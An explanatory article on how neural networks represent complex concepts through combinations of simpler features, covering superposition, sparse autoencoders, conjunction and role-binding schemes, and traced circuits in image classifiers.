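# How complex concepts are represented by combinations of simpler features, and why some combinations are ambiguous

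## Features, detectors and the codes that represent a concept

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. In a trained network, the activations carry information about the input: photographs of dogs produce one pattern and sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge produce another. The network might have a neuron that becomes active only for the Golden Gate Bridge. Or it might represent the bridge by activating neurons for bridges, the colour red and San Francisco together, each of which also responds to many other inputs. Does a network need a separate detector for every concept, or can it represent most concepts by combining shared features?

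Neuroscientists have long argued over the same choice in the brain. The standard example is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one's grandmother from any angle and to nobody else. Thorpe, in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, notes that recordings from single neurons in people seem to have found such cells, though he sees a problem in how often experimenters find them. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a scheme with one unit for each thing a "local representation". Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares it to a computer keyboard, where each character has its own key. The opposite is the ASCII code inside the computer, where each character is a pattern of bits and every bit is used in many characters.

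A local code is easy to read, but with N neurons it can represent at most N items. Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that even the billions of neurons in a human brain are far fewer than the stimuli a person has to tell apart. A local code also generalises badly, because what the system learns about one item doesn't carry over to others. Neurons therefore have to help represent more than one item. Codes can arrange this in quite different ways, which fail in different situations.

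### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and can use, such as "red" or "mentions tennis". A detector is the part of the network whose activity signals that a feature or concept is present. It may be a single neuron, a weighted combination of neurons or a small circuit.

"Feature" is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has discovered but no chemist has noticed. They settled on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded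 that it is slightly circular. The arithmetic of codes works with any of these definitions.

The activations of a layer with 512 neurons form a list of 512 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions between the neurons' activations. A single neuron is a direction too, the one in which only that neuron's activation changes. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction, and the network represents several features at once by adding their directions up. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write it as

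x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations for one input, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i (with length 1) and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the input, zero if it is absent. The features can be complicated functions of the image or text, and only the step from features to activations is a sum. Famous early evidence for this format came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". The way neurons compute is also a reason to expect this format. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear step, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature that lies along a direction without further processing.

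Suppose a layer has just two neurons, b is (0.1, 0.1), "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "square" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). An input with red at strength 2 and square at strength 1 produces the activations

(0.1, 0.1) + 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 0.9).

The obvious detector for "red" subtracts b, which leaves (2.6, 0.8), and measures how far the result extends along the direction of "red". It reads 2.6, but the true value is 2. The extra 0.6 comes from "square", whose direction overlaps with that of "red". This unwanted response of one feature's detector to another feature is called interference.

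Different weights remove it. A detector with the weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the direction of "red" and exactly 0 for that of "square", so it reads 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) builds on this difference between the direction that stores a feature and the weights that read it. The paper splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that other researchers have often treated as one. The first is that the activations are a sum of feature directions, and the second is that a weighted sum of activations can recover each feature. The second claim requires the weights of each detector to be nearly at right angles to the directions of all the other features, but the directions of "red" and "square" need not be at right angles to each other. This method fails when a third feature is stored on the same two neurons, because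 a set of weights in a plane can be at right angles to only one direction.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

In 1989 Simon Thorpe set out four codes by which neurons might represent coloured shapes. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, used them to clarify what people mean when they call a representation "distributed". Each neuron in these codes is either on or off. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen possible coloured shapes.

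The local code has sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. It seems to use more neurons than necessary, but it lets a later neuron respond to almost any set of coloured shapes, because each one has its own weight. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The code can also represent two different objects at once, since a red circle and a blue square each activate their own neuron. Its weakness is in handling new features. A fifth colour would require four more neurons, and nothing the network had learnt about squares would carry over to squares in the new colour.

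Olah also uses this code to warn that linear probes, which are simple detectors that researchers train on a network's activations, can detect a property that has no feature of its own. A probe for "red" would work perfectly here, with equal weights on the four neurons for red things, but the code has no "red" feature. It has only conjunctive features, each of which represents two properties occurring together in one thing, such as "red square".

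Thorpe's "semi-local" code uses eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and a green square activates the "green" and "square" neurons. This is a compositional code, which represents a thing by activating separate, reusable features. A later neuron can read either property directly, or it can respond only to green squares if its threshold is too high for one property to reach. The code can represent a green triangle even if the network has never been shown one, and adding a fifth colour takes only one more neuron. Compositional codes also make generalisation easier. In Foldiak and Endres's example, the right response to a scene with a tiger in it depends on the "tiger" component and hardly at all on the colour of the leaves, so it helps if a separate part of the code represents the tiger.

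When a code represents colour and shape as separate features, a neuron that compares their weighted sum with a threshold cannot pick out some groupings. Suppose a neuron should fire only for black circles and white triangles. The weights of "black" and "circle" together must exceed its threshold, and so must those of "white" and "triangle", while "black" with "triangle" and "white" with "circle" must stay below it. The first two sums must therefore total more than twice the threshold and the other two less. Both totals add the same four weights, so no choice of weights works. When two objects are in view, the code also doesn't show which colour goes with which shape.

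Thorpe's third code is dense. It has only four neurons, whose sixteen on-off patterns are just enough for the sixteen coloured shapes. A later neuron can pick out any one pattern, but to detect "green" it would have to separate four scattered patterns from the other twelve, and for most colours and shapes no weighted sum of the four neurons' activity can do that. The code can represent only one object at a time, since two superimposed patterns look like a third. It has no pattern left for a new coloured shape, and even if it did, an arbitrarily assigned pattern would not show that the object was green. Földiák similarly objects that random codes only let a reader identify known items, whereas a code built from meaningful features also shows in what respect two items are alike.

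The last code is a mixture. The colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. In Olah's example, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. For illustration, let B and C mean blue, A and C red, and all three black. Three more neurons can represent the shapes in the same way, which makes six in all. A later neuron can still read each colour. For green, it adds A and B and subtracts C twice, which gives 2 for green and 0 or less for the other three. New combinations of a known colour with a known shape work as they did with eight neurons. But a green thing next to a blue one switches on A, B and C, which is the pattern for black. Földiák calls a false item like this a "ghost" and expects more of them as the number of active units grows.

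Whether a network has its own detector for a concept depends on the concept, so the same network can use a local code for one concept and a distributed code for another. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, give the example of a network with one neuron for each letter, which has a local code for a single letter and a distributed code for a pair of letters. Similarly, the code with eight neurons is local for "green" and distributed for "green square". This is a reason to distrust a ranking of the four codes from local to distributed, which Thorpe's names for them suggest.

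### Composition and superposition

Olah proposes that "distributed" covers two strategies, composition and superposition. Composition represents one thing with several reusable features. Superposition stores more features than there are neurons, in directions that overlap slightly. The code with eight neurons uses only composition, and the dense code uses only superposition.

Composition and superposition compete for the same patterns of neuron activity. A group of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the network must distinguish 2ⁿ situations, so n cannot be larger than m. If the items never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ of them. Ten neurons can therefore represent up to ten freely combinable features or 1,024 mutually exclusive items. This trade-off matters because, as Olah observes, people sometimes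 credit distributed representations with generalisation to new cases, which comes from composition, and at the same time with a capacity beyond the number of neurons, which comes from superposition.

Most real features lie between these extremes, because they combine only a few at a time. A photograph shows perhaps a dozen of the thousands of things it could show. Features that are absent from most inputs are called sparse. When features are sparse, many combinations almost never occur, so the patterns that would represent them can be used for something else. With 1,000 features, of which at most five are present at once, there are about 8.3 trillion combinations, fewer than the number of patterns that 43 on-off neurons can form.

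That figure shows only that there is room for the features, not that a later neuron could read them. Garg and colleagues worked out how many neurons are needed to make features readable when activations can take any value. Suppose there are n features, with at most k present at once. If any method of reading them is allowed, a number of neurons in proportion to k log(n/k) is enough. If a weighted sum has to recover every feature to within a fixed error, about k² log n neurons are enough, and they prove that the number cannot be much smaller. The k² comes from overlaps between the directions that represent the features. Directions drawn at random in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, and their overlaps shrink with the square root of the number of neurons. When k features are present, their overlaps can add up, so each overlap has to be k times smaller to keep the total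 error the same, which takes k² times as many neurons.

Squaring the total number of features only doubles the number of neurons needed, while doubling the number of features active at once quadruples it. The number of neurons needed therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses the favourable case as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

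None of this proves that networks learn to use the room. Elhage and colleagues tested whether they do by training very small networks on artificial data. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and some features were given more importance than others. The network had to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a final step (a ReLU) that replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent zeros it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A linear network, without the ReLU, always kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

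If the pentagon is exactly regular and one feature is present at strength 1, the detectors of its two neighbours read 0.31 and the remaining two read −0.81. A small negative offset followed by the ReLU sets all four to zero, so the reconstruction is clean. If two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, the detector of the absent feature between them reads 0.62, while their own detectors read only 0.19 each. The firing of a detector when its concept is absent is called a spurious activation, and here it is stronger than the correct activations. With independent features that are zero 90 per cent of the time, two or more of the five occur together in about 8 per cent of inputs. At 99 per cent zeros, this falls to about one input in a thousand. Interference still occurs, but so rarely that storing the extra features is worthwhile. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)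 concludes that rare features are good candidates for sharing, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In real networks, the most visible symptom is the polysemantic neuron.

### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such neurons. If there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so some neurons must help represent several.

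Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. In the example with "red" and "square", there are only two features on two neurons, but the first neuron responds to both features because their directions don't line up with the neurons.

Bricken and colleagues found a subtler cause when they tried to build language models without superposition, in the extreme case by letting only one neuron be active at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic. A model with a single on-off neuron shows why. Suppose its text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model gets A right and must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between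 two words, but the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Ordinary training on text can therefore favour ambiguous neurons even without superposition, so a change of architecture is unlikely to give every neuron a single meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that do not match the neurons, researchers have to search for those directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues.

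An SAE learns both the strengths fᵢ and the directions dᵢ in the equation x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … from many examples of x alone. Its first layer, the encoder, computes each strength as a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU. Its second layer, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to b. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original activations, plus a penalty on the total of the strengths. The penalty is needed because, with more directions than neurons, infinitely many sums reproduce the same activations, and the penalty favours those in which most strengths are zero. Bricken and colleagues collected activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons over 8 billion data points and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions. They examined a set of 4,096 directions most closely.

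The researchers chose SAEs over more powerful methods partly because a method that is too good at untangling sums might recover information that the model itself cannot read. An SAE is built much like a layer of the model, so it has similar limits. The researchers also looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE had worked, but did not find a satisfactory one.

Bricken and colleagues call the learned directions "features". "Latents" is a more cautious word, because the training objective rewards sparse and accurate sums, and a latent may not match a feature the model uses.

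## Three ways to combine features: adding, requiring all, and assigning roles

An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a sum, so it assumes that the model combines features by adding their directions. But people also say a network "combines" features when a neuron responds only if two of them are present together, or when a representation records who did what to whom. These three operations keep different information about the constituents, the simpler features that help represent a more complex concept. The sentences "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are a good test because they contain the same words but mean different things.

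### Addition

If "dog", "bites" and "man" have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both sum to (1, 1, 1), because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. A later layer, however large, cannot determine from this sum who bit whom.

A later layer can still read each feature's strength by taking the inner product of the sum with that feature's direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results), with little error if the directions are nearly at right angles. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), a survey of ways networks might relate one vector to another, gives the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara. The sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector describes the scene quite well, but it is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other.

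Adding features gives similar combinations similar vectors. If "chases" has a direction at right angles to the other three, the sums for "dog bites man" and "dog chases man" have a cosine similarity of 2/3, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so part of what a later layer has learnt about one sentence also applies to the other. However, each word contributes less to the direction of the sum as the sum gets longer. The cosine between a sum of n such directions and any one of them is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three words and 0.1 for a hundred.

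Adding loses grouping as well as order, since (a + b) + (c + d) equals (a + c) + (b + d). Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, describe the problem under its older name, the "superposition catastrophe". If a network represents "a with b" and "b with c" at the same time by switching on a, b and c, the result is the same as for "a with c" and b alone. (Here "superposition" means any adding of patterns, not storing more features than there are neurons.) Repetition is also ambiguous, since "dog bites dog" gives (2, 1, 0), which could also mean one dog represented twice as strongly.

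### Conjunction

A conjunction tests whether several features are all present. The simplest version for two features is a single neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x might be the strength of "red" and y the strength of "square". For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sum x + y − 1 is −1, 0, 0 and 1. After the ReLU, the neuron is active only for the last input, where both features are present.

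Conjunctions solve the earlier problem of a neuron that should fire only for black circles and white triangles. If one neuron detects "black and circle" and another detects "white and triangle", a later neuron only has to add their outputs.

The neuron works as intended only if its inputs are 0 or 1. If "red" has strength 1.6 and "square" is absent, the neuron's activation is 0.6, which falsely indicates a red square. A red square whose two features each have strength 0.8 produces the same activation, so later neurons that read only this one cannot distinguish a faint red square from something intensely red. If both features have strength 0.5, the activation is 0 even though both are present. Interference can also cause a false activation, because "red" at strength 1 with 0.6 of interference from a third feature also gives 1.6.

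Raising the threshold doesn't fix this. A single feature can still activate the neuron if it is strong enough, and the neuron misses more faint pairs. If strengths are never negative, a network can instead compute x − ReLU(x − y), which always equals the smaller of x and y. This gives 0 for (1.6, 0) and 0.8 for (0.8, 0.8), but it takes two neurons and a subtraction.

A conjunction doesn't represent order either. A neuron for "dog and man" responds equally to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". It could distinguish them only if its inputs were already features such as "dog as the biter" and "man as the bitten".

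The inputs to such a neuron often come from a layer that stores its features in superposition. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out how many dimensions this layer needs for separate neurons to read every pairwise conjunction of its m features. Each neuron adds its readings for two features, which should come to 0, 1 or 2, and fires if the total exceeds 3/2. Suppose k features are active at once, with k growing far more slowly than m. With random directions and random inputs, about 8k log m dimensions are enough for every neuron to be right with high probability. Raising the threshold towards 2 reduces this to about 2k log m, because pairs with at most one active feature far outnumber pairs with two, so there are many more chances for false alarms than for misses. Garg and colleagues, who required accuracy on every possible input, found that the number of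 dimensions grows with k². Here it grows with k because the overlaps between directions mostly cancel on random inputs.

### Computing many conjunctions with few neurons

With one neuron for each pair, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons, and a million features need about 500 billion. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that each neuron can serve many pairs when few features are active at once. In this design, each neuron receives a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has an offset of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. We can then check whether "red" and "square" are both present by averaging the outputs of the neurons that receive both.

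Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each receives any given feature with a probability of 5 per cent. About 25 of them then receive both "red" and "square". If only these two features are active, all 25 have an activation of 1, so their average activation is 1. If "red" and "tennis" are active instead, only the neurons among the 25 that also receive "tennis" fire, typically about 5 per cent of them, so the average is about 0.05. Further active features add more error of this kind, which is why the scheme needs sparse inputs.

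According to the paper's abstract, a one-layer network can compute all the pairwise conjunctions of m features in this way with about m^(2/3) neurons, even if the input features are in superposition. For a million features, that would be 10,000 neurons, ignoring factors that are powers of log m. The theorems in the body of the paper give smaller numbers, about √m neurons for inputs in superposition and only a power of log m when each input feature has its own neuron. The exponent 2/3 also appears for deep networks in which layers that compute conjunctions alternate with layers that remove accumulated error.

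These results rest on several assumptions. Every feature is either 0 or 1, which rules out inputs like (1.6, 0). The number of active features has a fixed limit that does not grow with m. Each reading may be wrong by up to a chosen error ε, someone who knows the network's weights designs the readings, and m is very large. The requirement that m be very large matters a great deal in practice. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the bound for inputs with their own neurons contains the eighth power of log m, which for a million features is about 25 billion. The bound also has ε² in its denominator. If its unstated constant is 1, an error of 0.1 would require 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as would be needed to give each pair its own.

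Computing conjunctions is also harder than storing them when the designer can choose which pairs to compute. Shi and colleagues describe a lower bound by Adler and Shavit for networks whose weights can be set to compute any ordered list of n conjunctions. There are n! possible orders, so the weights must hold about n log n bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, each w neurons wide, has on the order of w² weights, so if each weight has limited precision, n cannot grow faster than w²/log w. By contrast, the number of sparse features that a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width. The bound is consistent with the design by Hänni and colleagues, which always computes all pairs, so its weights don't have to specify which ones.

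None of this shows that training finds such solutions. In a related experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight, it handled all 100, with five to seven neurons for each input and ten to twelve inputs for each neuron. So a small network can learn to share neurons in this way, at least on a task without conjunctions, but whether it does depends on the training objective.

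### Role binding

To represent who bit whom, a network has to record which word fills which role, which is a kind of binding. Paul Smolensky's *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) proposed a general method for this, the tensor product. He later used it in his reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique of neural networks. The method gives a vector to each role, such as "agent" (the one who bites) and "patient" (the one who gets bitten), and a vector to each filler, such as "dog". To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector and arranges the products in a grid. It then adds the grids for all the pairs.

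Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" be (0, 1), and let "agent" be (0.6, 0.8) and "patient" be (0.8, −0.6). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example can leave it out. Binding "dog" to "agent" gives a grid with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). Binding "man" to "patient" gives the rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). The sums for the two sentences are

dog bites man: first row (0.6, 0.8), second row (0.8, −0.6)

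man bites dog: first row (0.8, −0.6), second row (0.6, 0.8).

The two grids differ, and taking the inner product of each row with the vector for "agent" recovers who bit. This step is called unbinding. For "dog bites man", the first row gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the second gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for "dog". For "man bites dog", the same calculation gives (0, 1), the vector for "man".

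Unbinding is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. If "agent" were (1, 0) and "patient" were (0.6, 0.8), unbinding "dog bites man" with the vector for "agent" would return "dog" plus 0.6 times "man". The vectors for "red" and "square" had these same directions in the earlier example, and unbinding with the weights used there, (1, −0.75), would return only "dog". Such weights exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Two-dimensional role vectors therefore allow exact unbinding for at most two roles, and adding a role for the verb would require a third dimension.

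Role binding is closely related to conjunction. Smolensky's later paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes the grid as units that each compute the product of one feature of a role and one feature of its filler. When both features are 0 or 1, their product is their conjunction. If every filler and every role had a single neuron of its own, each unit in the grid would be a conjunctive feature such as "dog as agent". The tensor product adds regularity, because "dog" has the same vector in every role and every filler combines with a role in the same way. The scheme can therefore represent a pairing that has never occurred before. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted tensor products to the activations of neural networks, and in an exploratory test the fit carried over to filler-role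 pairs left out of the fitting.

### Cheaper binding at the price of noise

This regularity requires many dimensions. If fillers and roles both have D dimensions, the grid has D² entries, so vectors of length 1,000 need a million entries. Nested structures need even more. In "the cat sees that the dog bites the man", the dog is the agent in a clause that has its own role in the sentence, so representing it means multiplying three vectors, which takes D³ entries, or a billion. When there are few roles, the role vectors can be short, which keeps the grid small. Zhang and McCoy used 128 dimensions for fillers and four for roles in some of their experiments, which makes only 512 entries.

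Most other methods of this kind, which go by the name of vector symbolic architectures, compress the grid. The best known is Tony Plate's, from the early 1990s, which uses circular convolution to turn the D² products into D sums. If a is the filler and b the role, entry j of the result is

z_j = Σ_k b_k a_(j−k),

where the indices start at 0 and wrap round at the end. In two dimensions, this means adding up the two diagonals of the grid. "Dog bites man" becomes (0.6 − 0.6, 0.8 + 0.8) = (0, 1.6), and "man bites dog" becomes (0.8 + 0.8, −0.6 + 0.6) = (1.6, 0).

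The sentences still differ, although each now takes two numbers instead of four. Unbinding uses a similar operation, circular correlation. With the vector for "agent", it turns (0, 1.6) into (0.8 × 1.6, 0.6 × 1.6) = (1.28, 0.96), a very noisy version of the correct answer, "dog" (1, 0). A clean-up step then compares the result with a stored list of known vectors and picks the closest. The result scores 1.28 for "dog" and 0.96 for "man", so the step returns "dog", though by a much smaller margin than the full grid's 1 to 0.

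Two dimensions are far too few for this method in practice. With long random vectors, the errors mostly cancel, but noise still grows as the sum includes more pairs. Circular convolution also ignores the order of its two inputs, so binding "dog" directly to "man" gives the same vector as binding "man" to "dog". Using distinct role vectors, as in the example above, avoids this problem, as does shuffling the entries of one input in a fixed way before binding.

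Kleyko and colleagues compare a dozen schemes, which differ mostly in how they multiply vectors. Some multiply matching entries, and others use vectors of zeros and ones and record where two vectors disagree. Matrix binding looks most like what happens inside a language model. It represents the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices, one for each role, that map the same filler to different directions. If the matrices are random rotations, the directions for "dog" as agent and "dog" as patient are nearly at right angles, and we can read each of them with an inner product. Interference increases, however, because the same space now holds twice as many directions.

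Current language models are transformers, whose attention layers copy information from one word's position to another's. Wattenberg and Viégas note that each attention layer multiplies the information by matrices before adding it at the new position, much as matrix binding does. *Attention as Binding* (2025) similarly treats the vectors that attention uses to select information as roles, and the information it copies as fillers. These similarities in form do not by themselves show that a trained model uses attention layers to assign roles.

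### Mistaking one operation for another

An analyst usually sees only the activations and has to guess which operation produced them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe how this guess could go wrong. They argue from idealised cases and present their claims about real networks as conjectures.

Suppose a model has m features and stores ordered pairs as x + Ay, where A rotates the second item. An SAE will tend to find 2m directions, one for each feature in each position. "Dog" in first place and "dog" in second place appear as two latents at nearly right angles, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. The analyst sees a sum of 2m unrelated features, although the model has m features and two roles. Zhang and McCoy showed that this can happen with the activations of real models. They calculated the weights of an SAE directly from their fitted tensor products, with one latent for each pairing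 of a word with a grammatical position. This SAE was not trained, but it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the activations on average, slightly less than SAEs trained in the usual way. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even if its list of latents does not show their role structure.

Compressed tensor products could mislead in a different way. If a model binds any of m features to any other, the activations contain up to m² product directions, each of which looks like a conjunctive feature. With 1,000 features, that would be up to a million directions, many of them too rare for an SAE to find. Wattenberg and Viégas give "inspiring architecture" as an example of a combination that might be missing. They also note that Bricken and colleagues found one latent for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry,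 but none for English prepositions in general. Such latents could be conjunctions that the model learnt separately, or products of a general rule for combining a part of speech with a context.

The difference matters when trying to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a layer adds a rotated copy of the previous word's vector to each word's vector. Toxic content can then appear along a direction v for the current word and along Av, the rotated version of v, for the previous one. A probe trained on harmless words that follow toxic ones would find Av and predict toxicity well. But subtracting Av everywhere would leave v in place, and v may have more influence on what the model writes next. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this as one reason the best direction for predicting a behaviour is sometimes not the best for controlling it.

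Conjunctions are also easy to find when the model doesn't use them. Hänni and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, a weighted sum can read out any pairwise conjunction of sparse features. A probe that detects "red and square" may therefore be detecting a by-product of the layer's non-linear step.

The opposite error is to treat a representation as only a sum of features when the model has also assigned roles. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied a tool that other researchers had proposed for monitoring language models. The tool lists the words a model is internally disposed to say, so it would give much the same list for "the model plans to deceive the user" as for "the user plans to deceive the model". In three models, probes on the full activations identified each participant's role almost perfectly. Probes restricted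 to the part of the activations that the tool reads did worse than probes on a random part of the same size.

Wattenberg and Viégas propose a check for echo features. If a single matrix turns many latents into other latents with the same meaning, the matrix probably represents a role, since we would not expect unrelated features to fit this pattern.

| Operation | What it preserves | What it loses | What it costs |
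|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Which features are present, and roughly how strongly | Order, grouping and roles | No extra dimensions, but more interference with each added feature |
| Conjunction, ReLU(x + y − 1) | That both features are present, if inputs are 0 or 1 | The strength of each feature, and their order | One neuron per pair, or fewer shared neurons with some error |
| Tensor product | Which filler has which role | Nothing, if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others | D² numbers for pairs, D³ for one level of nesting |
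| Circular convolution | Which filler has which role, approximately | Exact values, and the order of the two vectors it binds | D numbers, plus noise and a stored list for clean-up |

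## Complex detectors assembled from simpler ones in trained networks

A network could build a car detector by combining the outputs of a wheel detector and a window detector. It could also learn to recognise cars directly from patches of colour and texture, and that detector might respond to the same photographs. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test whether activity in the wheel and window detectors causes the car detector to activate.

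One way to check whether a car detector is built from simpler detectors is to look at the weights. If the weight from the wheel detector to the car detector is large and positive, wheels make the car detector more active unless other inputs cancel their effect. Another way is to try to predict the car detector's activity from the activity of the simpler detectors. This is a weak test with ordinary photographs, because wheels, windows and cars nearly always appear together, so almost any part of a car predicts the detector's activity. Pictures with wheels but no car make the test stronger. The most direct test is to switch off the wheel detector, leave the photograph unchanged, and see whether the car detector becomes less active. But this intervention can push activations to values they never normally take, and its effects may then have little to do with how the network ordinarily works.

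### Curves, circles and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) traced several detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 back through its weights. Some neurons in an early layer respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. These curve detectors take their input mainly from simpler detectors for curves and lines.

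InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies one fixed grid of weights at every position in the image. The connection from an early curve detector to a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position of the small curve relative to the large one. When both detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The later detector therefore activates when small curves line up along the path of a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they inhibit the later detector. In the next layer, the curve detectors feed into detectors for shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.

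Much of the evidence for this account concerns only what the curve detectors respond to. Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the detectors as strongly as possible, collected photographs that activate them strongly, and tested them on artificial curves and rotated pictures. Different algorithms could produce the same results in these tests. To find out how the network computes the response, Olah and colleagues read the algorithm from the weights, then used it to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand. The handwritten version behaved much like the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes this reconstruction in detail. The reconstruction is good evidence that the algorithm is enough to produce the response, although the original also contains many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain.

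The car detector is a neuron several layers later. Its inputs include detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights for windows are positive at the top of the area it covers, and its weights for wheels are positive at the bottom. Suppose, for simplicity, that windows at the top and wheels at the bottom each have a weight of 1, that every other weight is 0, and that the neuron subtracts 1 before its ReLU. An upright car then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The same parts with the wheels on top give 0, so the neuron distinguishes a car from a jumble of car parts. Position distinguishes the arrangements here, as roles did for "dog bites man". As with the neuron for red squares, though, a single strong input can activate it.

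InceptionV1 has a separate car detector, but in the next layer it stores "car" in superposition, across neurons that mostly detect dogs. The weights show that the network mixes the car detector's output into these dog neurons, so they respond to both cars and dogs, but not mainly because the two have something in common.

Olah and colleagues found a longer circuit for dog heads. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads that face left and another detects heads that face right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron then responds to either. This is less crude than responding to any mixture of eyes, fur and snout, though a note in the essay adds that some parts of heads also influence the later detectors directly, bypassing both pathways. The researchers had not yet tested their account of this circuit by editing the weights, so the evidence for it was weaker than for the curves.

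### Logical formulas for neurons

Tracing weights by hand takes a lot of work for each neuron. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) instead automated the search for a logical formula that describes where a neuron is active, without using the weights. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that classifies photographs of scenes. They ran the network on images in which every pixel had labels from a list of 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects and colours. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5 per cent of pixels where it was most active. They then looked for a combination of concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that picked out the same pixels.

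The score for a formula is its "intersection over union" (IoU), the number of pixels that both the neuron and the formula mark, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If the neuron marks 100 pixels and the formula marks 200, and 50 of these are the same, the score is 50/250 = 0.2. A perfect match scores 1. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses a beam search. It first scores each concept alone and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these by one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

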